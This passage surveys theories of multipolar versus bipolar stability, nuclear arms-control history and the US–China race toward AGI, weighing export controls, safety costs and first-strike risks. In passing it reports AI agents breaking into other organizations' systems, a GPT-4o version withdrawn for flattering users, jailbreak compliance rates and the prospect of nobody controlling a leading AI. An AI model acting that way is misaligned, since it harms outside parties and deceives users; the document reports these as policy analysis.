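Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, argued that a world of many powers is more stable than a world of two. They called a system stable if it would probably keep its essential features, with most of its members surviving, no large-scale war, and no single nation becoming dominant. Their definition therefore requires more than one major power, so a peace like Rome's would not count as stable however long it lasted.

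When there are only two powers, every quarrel is between the same two sides, and each comes to see the other as the enemy. When there are more, an opponent on one issue can be an ally on another, and each government has to divide its attention among more countries. With five powers, each has four others to watch and can give each of them a quarter of its attention on average. An arms race that takes more attention than that is less likely to start.

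Kenneth Waltz argued the opposite in the same year. Wayman (1984) summarizes the reasoning in *Bipolarity and War*. During the Cold War, each superpower could retaliate after a nuclear attack, which deterred the other, and each was strong enough to restrain its own allies. When Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956, for example, the United States made them withdraw. In 1914, by contrast, Germany was in a weaker position and backed Austria-Hungary unconditionally in its quarrel with Serbia, because it could not risk losing its only ally among its European neighbors. Waltz also thought that governments with many rivals to watch would miscalculate more often.

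In Deutsch and Singer's model, even multipolar systems eventually destroy themselves, though a world of two tight blocs seemed much less stable. They hoped that a more multipolar world would allow time to find "more dependable bases for world order". This hope is close to the plurality condition.

### What quantitative studies of war find

Wayman tested both arguments on data about the great powers from 1815 to 1965, taken about every five years. Wayman measured the distribution of power separately from the pattern of alliances and found the two almost uncorrelated. Power counted as bipolar when the two strongest states held more than half of the great powers' total capabilities.

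By this measure, power was multipolar 34% of the time, and 27% of the great powers' interstate wars began in those years, a difference too small to mean much. But three quarters of the wars that began under multipolarity were large, including both world wars, compared with one quarter of those that began under bipolarity. By these figures, a large war was about twice as likely to start in a multipolar year as in a bipolar one.

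Alliances had a different effect. More war tended to follow in the twentieth century when the great powers were divided into two blocs, but in the nineteenth century more war followed when the blocs were loose, perhaps because governments that expected war left their alliances to keep their options open. If the twentieth century is the better guide, the safest arrangement would have two dominant powers and many countries allied with neither. Europe was moving toward this by the early 1970s.

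Wayman describes these results as preliminary. They weaken with different cutoffs, and wars affect alliances just as alliances affect wars. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita (not the co-author of the AGI race model) found that twentieth-century wars increased when there were more blocs. His study counted every state, not only the great powers. In its data for 1960, Finland and Mongolia formed a bloc of their own, which raised the number of possible pairs of blocs from 45 to 55, as much as NATO did. Geller and Singer cite an earlier judgment that research on whole systems has produced fewer solid findings about war than research on pairs of states.

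Nuclear weapons further complicate the comparison between bipolar and multipolar orders. Brooks and Wohlforth (2023), in *The Myth of Multipolarity*, point out that great-power wars broke out more than once a decade between 1500 and 1945, when multipolarity was normal. The superpowers avoided fighting each other throughout the Cold War, but they also had nuclear weapons, so nobody can say how much of the peace came from having only two superpowers. *Nuclear Technology, Multipolarity, and International Stability* (1966) describes a related conflict between balance-of-power theory, in which more powers are better, and arms-control theory, in which each new independent nuclear power is a threat.

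### When one power dominates

In *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, Wohlforth (1999) argued that American dominance after the Cold War was durable and peaceful. He reasoned that no country could hope to win a struggle with the United States for world leadership, so none would start one, and that the United States could calm disputes among the others. He thought the main danger was that the United States would lose interest in doing so.

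Monteiro (2011), in *Unrest Assured*, replies that the period was far from peaceful. The United States fought in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and was at war for 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War ended. Those 22 years make up less than 10% of American history but more than 25% of the country's time at war. Monteiro accepts that great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one, but argues that the dominant state may fight weaker ones, to change the world in its favor or to keep it as it is. If it withdraws, the weaker states may fight each other. Terhalle (2011), in *Is Unipolarity Peaceful?*, answers that a world with one great power is more peaceful than Monteiro's theory implies, and that the theory neglects domestic politics.

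Monteiro does not compare the number of wars with the number in other periods, and two decades is too short to test such a theory. We can also learn little from the evidence about a state with a decisive strategic advantage, because the United States did not have one. Monteiro would call a state a hegemon if it controlled every other country's external behavior, and says that the theory would then no longer apply.

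### How many powers there are today

Political scientists also disagree about whether today's world is multipolar. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that a multipolar world needs at least three roughly matched states at the top, and that no third country comes close to the United States or China. They also put the United States well ahead of China and call today's order "partial unipolarity". Among the world's 2,000 largest companies, American firms earn the largest share of profits in 74% of industries and Chinese firms in 11%. China has more than a third of the American level in only two of the 13 kinds of military equipment that Brooks and Wohlforth list as letting the United States control the air, the open sea and space.

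Shifrinson (2023), in *The Long Unipolar Moment?*, objects that great powers have rarely been equals. Austria-Hungary was far weaker than the strongest states in 1914, but other governments still had to reckon with it. By that standard China is clearly a great power, and India and Japan have a better claim than their budgets suggest. In the same collection, Anne-Marie Slaughter adds the European Union, whose economy was worth $17.8 trillion when China's was worth $19.4 trillion. Bilahari Kausikan, a former head of Singapore's foreign ministry, argues that control of an important resource or trade route can matter as much as a large army. Brooks and Wohlforth (2023), in *Brooks and Wohlforth Reply*, answer that the scholars who coined the term "polarity" meant the distribution of resources, not influence.

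The case that the world has two leading powers has become stronger since then. *Back to Bipolarity* (Lind, 2024) compares countries on many dimensions and concludes that China is a superpower, while Russia and India are not even great powers. But *Two's company, three's a crowd* (2024) counts Russia as a third power. *India may want a multipolar world* (Mohan, September 2026) notes that China now produces about three fifths of the BRICS countries' combined output, and the United States nearly three fifths of the G7's. Mohan describes a world economy led by two countries but a more complicated military balance, because Russia is still strong. *A bipolar world is taking shape* (Tan, 2026) reports that in the same month Xi Jinping proposed regular military dialogue with Washington and better arrangements for communicating in a crisis.

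Much of this dispute is about definitions. A country can resist domination without being the equal of the United States, and the plurality condition requires only that it can resist. Monteiro lists eight countries besides the United States whose nuclear weapons could deter any attacker: Britain, China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia. The world is multipolar in this sense even if Brooks and Wohlforth are right about resources. Whether it stays multipolar may depend on whether nuclear weapons still deter attacks once AGI exists.

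In an essay in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even an attacker with AGI could not be sure of destroying a rival's whole nuclear arsenal. The attacker could not rehearse under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons unpredictably and keep important systems offline. Karl Mueller warns in the same volume that a government might still attack first because it wrongly believed that its rival was close to being able to destroy its arsenal.

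### A new world order twenty days before the bomb

Governments once set up a new world order just before a decisive weapon appeared. Fifty countries signed the UN Charter in San Francisco on June 26, 1945, and the United States tested the first atomic bomb on July 16. A few American, British and Canadian officials knew about the project, and Soviet leaders had learned of it from spies, but most of the governments that signed knew nothing about it. The Charter does not mention atomic energy. John Foster Dulles, who advised the American delegation and later became secretary of state, said in 1953 that the delegates would have written much stronger provisions on armaments if they had known about the bomb.

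The new order still helped somewhat by giving governments a place to negotiate. The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission on atomic energy. But the Charter also gave five countries a veto in the Security Council, which soon became an obstacle to controlling the bomb. A world order can therefore be in place before a new technology and still be poorly suited to it, if its designers don't know what is coming. Governments today know about AI, but they disagree about what it will be able to do and when, so they could make a similar mistake.

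### Inspection first or disarmament first

In January 1946 the American government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, then undersecretary of state, to propose a policy on atomic weapons. Most of the ideas came from the committee's advisers, a group chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the most influential adviser. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, published that March, rejected a simple ban backed by inspections. If every country could mine and enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to guess what each government intended, and a government could quickly turn its plants to making bombs.

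The report proposed instead that an international authority carry out all the dangerous work, including mining uranium, enriching it and producing plutonium. Countries could do safer work, such as medical research, under license. This would make inspection much easier because any uranium mine outside the authority's control would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would also have plants and time to respond.

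President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the UN commission, and Baruch made it stricter. The Baruch Plan of June 14, 1946, required swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had, but only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed keeping the veto and reversing the order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls.

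Each sequence would have left one side exposed. Baruch's required the Soviet Union to stop its own bomb project and open its territory to foreigners while the United States still had a monopoly. Gromyko's required the United States to destroy its bombs, perhaps ten in all, without knowing whether Soviet scientists were building their own. Stalin had in fact ordered a crash program in August 1945. The UN commission backed the American approach in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent. In 1947 the Soviet government offered periodic inspections of the plants that countries declared, which would have done little to find secret ones. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

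Smaller steps might have reduced the exposure, with the Soviet Union opening a few mines to inspection each time the United States dismantled a bomb. But Stalin would probably have rejected any plan that stopped the Soviet project before it succeeded, so a better sequence alone might not have been enough. The American monopoly did not persuade the Soviet Union to accept controls, and it gave Stalin a strong reason to catch up.

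### Russell's forecast of world government or catastrophe

In the 1950 essay "The Future of Mankind", the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that one of three things would happen by the end of the century, unless something unforeseeable intervened. Either human life would end, civilization would collapse after a huge loss of population, or a single government would hold "a monopoly of all the major weapons of war". Russell expected that if governments let things drift, the Soviet Union would build up a large stock of atomic bombs, and "when that time comes there will be an atomic war".

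None of the three had happened by 2000. Even the United States, by then much stronger than any other country, had no such monopoly. People have explained the failure of the forecast in several ways:

- **Retaliation.** Both superpowers built forces that could survive a surprise attack, such as missiles on submarines, so neither could save itself by striking first.
- **Changed beliefs.** Some politicians in Russell's time still spoke of nuclear war as something a country could win. In 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that nobody could.
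- **Slow progress in defense.** Bombs became far more powerful after 1950, but nobody developed a reliable defense against a large missile attack. In 1972 the superpowers also agreed to limit their defenses.
- **Luck.** During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

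These explanations have different implications for AGI. If peace depended on military technology changing slowly, AGI could end it. If it depended on leaders learning to fear war, leaders might learn to fear an AI race as well, but AI has not produced anything comparable to Hiroshima. If it depended on luck, it is a poor guide to whether peace would survive AGI.

The world could have avoided nuclear war even if the danger was large. With a 1% risk of nuclear war each year, the chance of getting through 50 years without one is about 61%. With a 2% risk it is 36%, and with a 4% risk it is 13%. Russell was too confident, but the danger may still have been higher than any government would knowingly accept. The record also shows that a forecaster can list the possible outcomes and leave out the one that happens. In 1950, it would have seemed unlikely that several hostile powers would avoid both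 a common government and a major war with each other, but they have done so for more than 70 years. People who expect AGI to lead quickly to either a single ruler or a disaster could be making the same mistake.

### Agreements that came before a technology was in full use

Governments have sometimes restricted a military activity before it became common. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the Moon. A 1995 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently.

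| Agreement | How long the talks took | Date | State of the technology or activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague declaration on gas | About ten weeks | July 1899 | No army had used gas shells on a large scale |
| Antarctic Treaty | About 18 months | December 1959 | No nuclear tests and little military activity there |
| Outer Space Treaty | About six months, after UN resolutions in 1963 | January 1967 | No nuclear weapons in orbit |
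| Blinding-laser protocol | About two years, after eight years of campaigning | October 1995 | A few models existed, but no army used them widely |
| Geneva Protocol on gas and germ warfare | About six weeks | June 1925 | Ten years after the first large gas attack |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Nearly five years | August 1963 | After hundreds of nuclear tests |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | About three years | July 1968 | Five countries had tested nuclear weapons |
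| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | About nine months | September 1987 | After decades of commercial use |
| START I | About nine years, with a break | July 1991 | After decades of nuclear arms racing |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | About 12 years | January 1993 | After use in several wars |

In each of the three early cases that succeeded, governments gave up something they did not much want. Antarctica was remote, and nobody could make money by mining it. Nuclear weapons in orbit would have been more expensive and less accurate than missiles on the ground. Armies had better ways to fight than blinding people, and the Red Cross had spent years persuading governments that the practice was abhorrent.

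The treaties were also narrow. Armies kept the lasers that measured distances and guided bombs, and the superpowers kept their spy satellites and long-range missiles. The Soviet Union deployed a missile that would drop its warhead before completing an orbit of the Earth, and argued that this made the missile legal.

Washington and Moscow signed treaties on Antarctica and outer space in the middle of the Cold War. Seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and in 1952 Argentine troops had fired over the heads of a British party there. The Antarctic Treaty froze these claims without recognizing or rejecting them. It also let each of the original parties inspect the others' stations at any time, which was easier to accept because nobody had much to hide there. These cases support making a limited agreement on AI more than they support waiting for a stable world order.

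Early agreements can also fail. Germany had accepted the 1899 Hague declaration, which banned shells for spreading poison gas, but in 1915 it released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres and argued that cylinders were not shells. The same conference also placed a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. When governments considered renewing that ban in 1907, airplanes had made air attack look more useful, and France, Germany and Russia did not sign. A weapon is easier to ban before any army depends on it, but the ban may not hold once someone finds the weapon useful.

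### Agreements that followed a crisis

Larger changes have usually come after disasters. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, and the United Nations followed the Second. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, exists because of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the modern taboo against chemical weapons is due in large part to their use in the trenches of the First World War.

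A crisis can make governments act quickly. Near the end of the Second World War, they finished the UN Charter after two months in San Francisco, working from a draft the main Allies had prepared the year before. A crisis can also break a deadlock in older talks. American, British and Soviet negotiators had discussed a nuclear test ban since 1958, and after the Cuban missile crisis they completed a partial one in less than two weeks in Moscow. But if the first great disaster from AGI were a permanent loss of control, it would be too late to negotiate. A smaller accident might prompt negotiations, but nobody can know whether one would come first.

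Chesterman cites the Montreal Protocol as an example of swift action in other circumstances. Scientists had warned in 1974 that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1985 British researchers reported a large hole over Antarctica. Governments then agreed to cut production after about nine months of talks. Only a few companies made the chemicals, and DuPont, the largest, had come to support international limits. The industry also expected to sell substitutes.

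### What carries over to AI

Most earlier treaties restrained governments that owned or bought the technology. In AI, as Chesterman points out, private companies decide what to build, how fast, and with which safeguards. In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, UN members committed to keeping their digital technology laws in line with human rights, but only "called on" companies to respect those rights. Governments have considerable power over companies when they choose to use it. American export controls limit other countries' access to advanced chips, and in January 2025 the Biden administration also restricted the export of some model weights. The next administration declined to enforce that rule. A treaty on AGI would therefore need governments to keep regulating their companies after a change of leadership.

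The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can restrain private producers, especially when there are only a few. But refrigerator makers could switch to other chemicals, whereas AGI has no substitute. A ban on AGI could also cost companies most of their expected profits, while the ban on blinding lasers cost them almost nothing. A rule that affected only the most dangerous systems would be more like the early treaties, if governments could define those systems clearly.

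AI also changes faster than governments usually negotiate. The blinding-laser protocol took almost ten years from the start of the campaign, even though few armies wanted the weapon. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the same convention in 2014, and a group of experts has met every year since 2017. Chesterman describes their progress as halting at best, partly because they cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. The states most able to deploy such weapons have also tended to be the least willing to accept even voluntary commitments. If AGI arrives before 2030, a treaty that took as long as the one on lasers would come too late. The talks on outer space are more encouraging because they took only six months, but those governments had already agreed on the main principles in 1963.

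AI is also harder to inspect than nuclear programs, which need visible, specialized facilities. Its civilian and military uses are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's economic and military secrets. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe therefore place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed to solve a similar problem by making the dangerous activity itself illegal outside an international authority. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to control the largest data centers, because advanced chips, like uranium, are physical and scarce. But an authority that did this today would take over a large part of the world economy, whereas the nuclear industry was tiny in 1946.

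The greatest difference between AGI and nuclear weapons is that people can copy software. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the first atomic test and could still help keep most countries from getting the bomb, because each new nuclear state had to obtain its own enriched uranium or plutonium. A copy of an AGI's weights would work as well as the original for anyone with enough chips, and nobody could recall it. An agreement to stop AGI from spreading would therefore have to take effect before anyone stole or published the weights.

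## Winning a lead first

A government that doubts any agreement will arrive in time can try to win instead. Supporters of the lead-first approach usually have the United States in mind, and their case depends on four premises:

1. AGI can give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage.
2. Someone will build AGI soon, whatever the favored side does.
3. The favored side would use AGI better than its rivals.
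4. The leader can spend its lead on safety, or use it to get a settlement on good terms.

### Three versions of the case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential early case for this in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He compares the effect of superintelligence to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He thinks such a lead would be decisive even against a nuclear power. Better sensors might find its submarines, tiny drones might sabotage its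 missiles, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained.

The United States could "cash in" part of its lead, for example by pausing for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure its AI was safe. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would also offer China a deal. China would accept rules on safety and nonproliferation in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of noninterference. Aschenbrenner considers an earlier treaty fanciful because each side would be too tempted to break it if a few months' lead could be decisive.

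Anthropic's *2028* (2026) sets a more specific goal, a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. In one of its two scenarios, the United States tightens its controls on chips, and China doesn't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models stay a few months behind and spread around the world because they are cheap. Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies to release models without enough testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also thinks safety talks with China would go better if the United States were far ahead. Unlike Aschenbrenner, Anthropic expects a contest with no finish line. Anthropic would profit from policies that hold back its Chinese competitors.

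The Trump administration makes a simpler case for racing, which includes no plan to slow down after getting ahead. Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins" and that winning would help address the technology's risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also called AI companies' warnings "a hoax" (The Straits Times, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*) and wrote that the only safeguard the country needs is a strong and smart president.

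### How export controls could widen the gap

Frontier AI requires huge numbers of advanced chips. American companies design most of them, and a few allied countries supply the machines that make them. In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of these chips and machines to China, and it added further restrictions in 2023 and 2024, as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) recounts. The restrictions limit both the chips Chinese companies can buy and those they can make themselves. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic also expects the advantage to compound, because a lab with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms.

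American policy has not been consistent. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. The conditions include a 25% tariff and a cap on shipments at half of US sales (Esposito and Sergi, 2026, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*). Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ ανοίγει τον δρόμο της Nvidia προς την Κίνα* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that these exports would cut the American advantage in compute from about 10:1 to at most 5:1. But in April 2026 the US commerce secretary said that no Chinese company had bought any H200s yet, because Beijing wanted investment to go to domestic chips, according to the Straits Times' *US-China rivalry over AI and chips intensifies ahead of Trump-Xi summit*.

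The administration tightened the rules again in November 2026. Overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies must now identify their users, as ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) explains. Owners of Nvidia chips abroad also need an American license to lease significant computing power to Chinese companies. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites Institute for Progress estimates that remote access supplies about 24% of China's AI compute and smuggling about 22%.

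If the United States could end both, China would keep 54% of its compute, and the American advantage would grow by a factor of about 1.85. By the rule of thumb that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, this would add roughly three to six months, turning a seven-month lead into one of 10 to 13 months. That barely reaches the bottom of Anthropic's range, so the plan also depends on stopping distillation. Enforcement will also be incomplete. The United States had only eight export-control officers abroad in 2025, though Mint expects 20 by the end of 2026. Some data-center owners may also find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China than to find new customers.

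Chip controls also cannot stop a Chinese lab from publishing the weights of a model it has already trained, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) notes that export controls have rarely stopped a technology from spreading in the long run. This record matters less if AGI is only a few years away, because the controls would need to work only until then.

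### Is a faster race safer?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a separate argument for speed. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. The United States and the Soviet Union were similarly uncertain about each other between 1945 and 1962, and had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten this period. AGI might then help to prevent wars, for example by simulating how an adversary would react to a blockade.

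Suppose uncertainty about AGI creates a 1% risk of war each year. The total risk is about 18% if AGI takes 20 years and about 10% if it takes 10. But if hurrying doubles the yearly risk, the total over 10 years is about 18% again. Kreps assumes that governments can observe each other's progress through signs such as test results and computing power. She concedes that a state that is open about its progress may lose out to a secretive one, and a race would make this worse. She also assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so her argument is weaker if the wait will be short anyway. AGI might also start a new period of uncertainty over who will reach superintelligence first.

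This argument doesn't depend on which country wins. If the aim is to end the uncertainty quickly, holding back Chinese AI could even be counterproductive, since it might leave China unsure of its position for longer.

Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, thinks speed itself is the danger. He predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, which leaves little time to prepare. He fears a "flash war", in which automated military systems react to each other and escalate before anyone can intervene, much as automated trading contributed to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Like Karl Mueller, he also worries that a government that fears for its nuclear arsenal might strike first. Better information would reduce that fear, as Kreps hopes, but only if governments get it before they have to decide whether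 to attack.

### Can a lead of months become domination?

Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War requires a longer lead than the United States has today. If AI compresses a century of military progress into a decade, each year of lead is worth ten years of ordinary progress. A lead of two to three years would then match the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years, but a lead of seven months would be worth only about six years. For seven months to be worth 20 years, military technology would have to advance about 34 times as fast as usual. Aschenbrenner argues that months could still be enough in a very rapid intelligence explosion, perhaps through superhuman hacking that shuts down the other side's forces.

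In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. That is a gap of more than four centuries, whereas at Aschenbrenner's rate, three years would equal about 30. Both men want democracies to lead, but their comparisons differ more than tenfold for the same lead, and neither is based on measurements.

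Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. In the same collection as Kreps and Brundage, James Fearon argues that even a perfect missile defense would not protect an attacker, because its enemy could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the attacker's cities the way traffickers smuggle drugs. If Fearon is right, winning the race would not let the United States dominate China, and coming second would be much less frightening.

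Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt more generally that a lead in AI would be enough to dominate other countries. If AI capability were measured in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. The leader would need a wide gap, and then factories and time to turn its better AI into large numbers of weapons. An intelligence explosion might open such a gap quickly, but it would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the leading AI, in which case no state would have the advantage.

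According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), some advocates of a lead also believe that, past a certain point, the leader can keep or widen it indefinitely. So far there is little sign of this. American companies attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China, and the United States had about ten times as much compute. Yet *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that these resources had not produced a lasting gap in capability. Most of this evidence comes from before AI began doing much of the work of AI research, so it does not rule out that a lead could start to widen.

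### Theft and imitation

A rival that copies the leader does not need to match its spending. The American government has accused half a dozen Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", which Beijing denies, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). One of the companies, Moonshot, released Kimi K3, a model that almost matched the best American ones. A White House official accused Moonshot of getting Nvidia chips illegally and of using others remotely through Thailand. If these accusations are true, better enforcement could widen the lead, as Anthropic hopes. But they would also mean that a Chinese company was still close to the frontier after four years of controls.

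Stealing a model's weights would be even quicker. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale. A company at the highest level could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. In 2025, experts generally put AI companies at level two or three. Reaching level four or five would probably take much longer than a few months.

Aschenbrenner also worries that if China stole an automated AI researcher, it could start its own intelligence explosion and might finish first by being less careful. A leader with weak security could therefore make the world less safe by racing ahead, since a more reckless rival could steal the dangerous AI it develops. This suggests that a country should secure its labs before trying to lengthen its lead.

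### Do leaders slow down when they are ahead?

Ordinary safety rules cost very little time. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, made an estimate in late 2025 that starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute. He put the cost of testing a model for dangerous abilities at about $25 million, when training a model like GPT-6 might cost $25 billion to $75 billion. That is a thousandth of the training cost or less. People at AI labs told him that the full burden, including staff and delays, would be closer to 1%. Alexander allowed another 1% for future rules, such as outside audits and devices that report where chips are. A 2% burden would reduce the American advantage from 10 to about 9.8. At one to two years for a tenfold advantage, the loss of time is

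log₁₀(10/9.8) × (1 to 2 years) ≈ 3 to 6 days.

More serious precautions take more time. Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks, and a seven-month lead would cover about five such delays. The six-month pause Aschenbrenner has in mind would use up nearly all of it. The United States can therefore adopt ordinary safety rules now without first extending its lead, but it might need a longer lead for a long pause.

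A government that has a lead may still refuse to use it to slow down. After the September 2026 summit with Xi, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was leading China "by a lot", CBS News reports. Similarly, by late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near an atomic bomb, but the Manhattan Project continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left on grounds of conscience. The war against Japan gave the others a reason to stay, so this is not a pure case of a leading country declining to slow down.

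Competition inside the leading country is another obstacle. The top American companies are only a few months apart, so a national lead over China gives no single company much time to pause. In September 2026, several of their leaders supported a coordinated slowdown. David Sacks replied that a company worried about its own models could slow down without anyone's permission. But a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its American competitors. To use a national lead for safety, the government would probably have to make all of them slow down together.

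Brundage's essay gives evidence that these competitors already cut corners. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Outside testers got a few days to a few weeks with new models, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage concedes that practice had made testing faster, but companies were still releasing models with flaws they could easily have found. OpenAI, for example, had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users.

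Racing also makes safety research less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a test for dangerous behavior does little good if the developer can't stop after a bad result. And if racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

### How a rival might respond

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing as a game between two states, then revise the payoffs to reflect their objections.

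| What the states do | Payoffs in the case for racing | Revised payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

With the original payoffs, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. The revised payoffs for racing are lower, both when the two states race, because of the added danger, and when only one does, because winning may not bring domination. But these changes alone do not make restraint the better choice. If the rival holds back, racing and restraint both give 3, and if the rival races, racing gives 1 and restraint gives 0.

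The argument for restraint therefore also depends on the claim that racing provokes the rival. Suppose the rival will certainly race if the first state does, and will race with probability r if the first state holds back. With the revised payoffs, racing gives 1 and restraint gives 3(1 − r) on average, so restraint is better if r is less than two thirds. With the original payoffs, r would have to be less than one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the payoffs to matter, so these thresholds are just illustrative, but they show how much the choice depends on what China would do if the United States did not race.

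*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and warns that American talk of a race will persuade it to try. Anthropic replies that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that its big chip programs began years before the export controls. The controls seem to have strengthened China's drive for self-sufficiency. In April 2026 DeepSeek released its first model optimized for Huawei's chips, and Beijing adopted rules allowing countermeasures against foreign restrictions. But making its own chips is different from starting a crash program to build superintelligence.

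A rival that expected to lose could also attack, despite the danger of nuclear retaliation. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, but also that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. The danger of an attack would be greatest if one side could see that the other's AI was going through an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner admits that the incentives for a first strike would initially be "tremendous". His plan adds to the danger because the United States would offer China a deal only once an American victory was clear, which is also when China would have the most to gain from an attack. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from there.

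### Who would win, and what they would offer

Anthropic gives several reasons to prefer an American lead. China already uses AI for censorship and for surveillance in Xinjiang, and more powerful systems could make repression cheaper and more thorough. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results. When the American government tested models with a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

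These figures mainly concern misuse. They do not show that American companies can align a superintelligence, and those companies' own agents broke into other organizations' systems in 2026. An American winner might not stay democratic, and Rendall and colleagues add that the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. The third premise is therefore better supported as a claim about political freedom than as one about keeping AI under control.

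The precedent for a settlement on good terms is weak. Aschenbrenner cites the nuclear deal in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for nonproliferation. But that deal came after five countries had tested nuclear weapons, and Washington and Moscow negotiated it together. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed while it was the only nuclear power, had already failed.

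Other countries would also find it hard to trust an offer from a winner. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explains why other governments might be extremely concerned if only the United States had powerful AI, and considers how the United States could reassure them. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI follows, use hardware that keeps its AI from having certain capabilities, or limit its own war powers. Such promises would be most convincing if the United States made them before it won and if other countries could check them. That would mean negotiating much earlier than Aschenbrenner recommends.

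### What success would do to a multipolar world

Winning the race in Aschenbrenner's sense would end the multipolar world. He writes that he doesn't know what the right values are, and hopes superintelligence will leave room for very different ones. But under his deal, China's independence would depend on an American promise that China could not enforce. Supporters can reply that a Chinese victory would also end multipolarity, on worse terms. That is a good reason to stop China from winning, but it does not require the United States to dominate China.

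Amodei prefers a coalition of democracies that share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. The coalition would admit more countries over time, ideally until the whole world had joined. Each member would keep its sovereignty, but its ability to resist the United States would depend on having chips and models that Washington could not cut off.

A lead of 12 to 24 months might also not give a decisive advantage, especially if nuclear deterrence still worked. The world would then stay multipolar, but China could refuse the settlement the lead was supposed to secure.

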